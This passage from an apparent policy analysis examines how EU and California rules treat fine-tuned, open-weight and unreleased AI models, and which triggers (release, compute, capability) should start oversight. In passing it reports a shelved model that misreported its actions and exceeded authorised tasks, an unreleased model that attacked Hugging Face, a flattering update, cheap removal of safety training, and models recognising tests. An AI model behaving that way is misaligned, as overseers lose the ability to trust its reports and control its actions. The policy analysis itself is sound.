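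A modifier that exceeds the threshold for a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. For other models, its duties cover only its own changes and the data it added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the high threshold will spare most companies that fine-tune models. California's law is also unlikely to apply to them, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it itself uses, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of compute.

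The test's weakness is that small modifications can have large effects. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions that materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models with far less than a third of the original compute. Removing safeguards is even cheaper. In 2023, Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200.

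The Commission partly answers this when it justifies the limit by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including attempts to remove safeguards, and allow for them in its own assessment. That division of responsibility is sensible for common kinds of retraining, but it works less well for methods invented after the model's release.

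### Open weights in new research

Suppose a doctoral student downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to deceive people so that she can study how to detect deception. As long as she keeps the retrained model on an isolated computer, her work looks like research that the AI Act exempts. She might then upload the new parameters to a public repository, and the Commission lists uploading as a way of placing a model on the market. Even so, she would almost certainly have no duties as a provider, because she would have to be uploading the parameters in the course of a commercial activity and her modification would have to pass the compute test.

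The developer that released the original parameters has duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risk. The licence must also permit commercial use, so a developer that allows only research, perhaps out of caution, doesn't qualify for the exemption.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. Someone retraining one for cyberattacks can get as close to the frontier as the student can. Their intentions and results differ, but the compute test can't distinguish between them because both can stay far below the limit.

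### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

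Which European rules apply depends on where the model's parameters came from. If OpenAI made GPT-6.1 by training the original Astra further, the Commission would regard both as one model, which was already on the market. OpenAI would then have to consider in its continuing risk assessment whether the version already on sale had the tendencies shown in the failed tests, and could not treat those tests as mere research.

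If GPT-6.1 came from a new pre-training run, it was a separate model that never reached the market. The research exclusion could cover it, provided that OpenAI's internal use didn't count as placing it on the market or putting it into service. GPT-6.1 could lose this protection if OpenAI trained the same base further and sold the result in Europe, because that product's lifecycle would start with the original pre-training run and include the work on GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.2, which followed in November, was trained from that base, this has already happened.

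California law would not have required a transparency report on GPT-6.1, because OpenAI never deployed the model. If staff used it, or a model trained from it, in their work, OpenAI should have included its assessment of the catastrophic risks in a summary to the state. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model that falls short of that bar may still be acceptable for internal use, which makes the summary more important.

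### The model behind the mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that others might contain errors.

Publishing a model's work gives nobody else access to the model, so publishing the manuscripts alone seems unlikely to place it on the European market. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed for scientific research, along with their output, and mathematics seems to count as such research. However, the exemption applies only if OpenAI developed the model specifically and solely for research, which would be difficult to claim for a general-purpose model, especially if staff also used it for programming.

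The Act can apply to AI systems outside Europe when people in the Union use their output. Read literally, this might cover a system if a mathematician in Paris builds on one of the proofs. Even then, few of the Act's duties for AI systems would apply, because most of them concern high-risk uses such as hiring, and proving theorems isn't a high-risk use.

In California, the manuscripts don't count as deployment either. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI would have to manage the catastrophic risks of using it internally and give the state a summary of any assessment. The manuscripts wouldn't add to that duty, but they are public evidence that the company has an unusually capable model. A regulator could reasonably ask what else the model can do, since some of the reasoning needed for a long proof might also help find software flaws.

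### Release, compute or a change in capability

A legislator can choose among three main triggers for monitoring: a release, an amount of training compute, and a change in what a model can do or what its developer uses it for. The table gives one case each trigger would catch and one it would miss.

| Trigger | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Release | GPT-6 Astra, which came with a system card and a training summary | The unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face |
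| Training threshold | GPT-6.1 Astra, almost certainly above 10²⁵ FLOP, although OpenAI shelved it | DeepSeek's R1, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Change in capability or use | Astra in August, when OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities | The flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no specific test for flattery |

Rules that take effect at release have a clear start date that outsiders can verify. But they would never have applied to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, has the same weakness. It directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, but Kwon and Casper find that its enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases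 a system.

A compute threshold applies earlier and covers models that never leave the company, unless the law also makes release a condition. It can miss a capable model trained with less compute. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its underlying model was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, pre-training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The reinforcement learning added comparatively little. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, but only if it knows the model exists.

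Training compute also doesn't change when a developer gives a finished model new powers. A model that could only answer questions becomes more dangerous once it can edit the company's software.

A trigger based on capability or use is closest to the danger. It is also the easiest to evade, because the developer chooses the tests and a model may recognise them. Changes in use can be easier to verify than changes in capability. A law could require a new assessment the first time an AI system can do any of the following without a person's approval:

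- change software that the company or its customers rely on
- start a training run
- reach the open internet

An inspector could check these events against records of the system's permissions. This would not have caught the flattering update, and it would catch an accidental escape only if someone were watching for it. But it would force a company to reconsider the risks when it started using an experimental model in its daily work, even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

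The three triggers work better together. The authority could use a compute threshold to decide which developers and models to follow, and a model could need another assessment when it gains new permissions or its capabilities jump. Developers could still have to publish documents for customers and outside researchers when they release a model. A developer would then gain little by delaying a release or calling a model experimental.

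### Keeping ordinary research exempt

Most AI research poses little danger, and reporting duties could harm it. A university group might abandon an experiment rather than write a quarterly report that a company with thousands of employees could assign to its lawyers. Researchers also need to produce dangerous behaviour deliberately to study it, for example by training a small model to deceive. If every such experiment led to inspections, fewer people would do this work, and developers would learn less about how to detect deception in large models.

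A compute threshold protects small groups fairly well without requiring officials to decide what counts as research. The Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP. Eight H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about a year to reach that level and about a century to reach 10²⁵. The Commission raised the lower figure after a public consultation, partly because its earlier examples included models that non-commercial groups had trained only for research.

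The drawback is that an authority will learn late about methods that start in small experiments, but most of the methods it wants to know about will eventually need larger runs. For large developers, the exemption should depend on what a model can access and what it does. Lighter reporting is reasonable for a frontier model on an isolated test system, though the model still needs protection against theft. If the company connects the same model to its live systems, a research team's involvement is a poor reason to exempt it.
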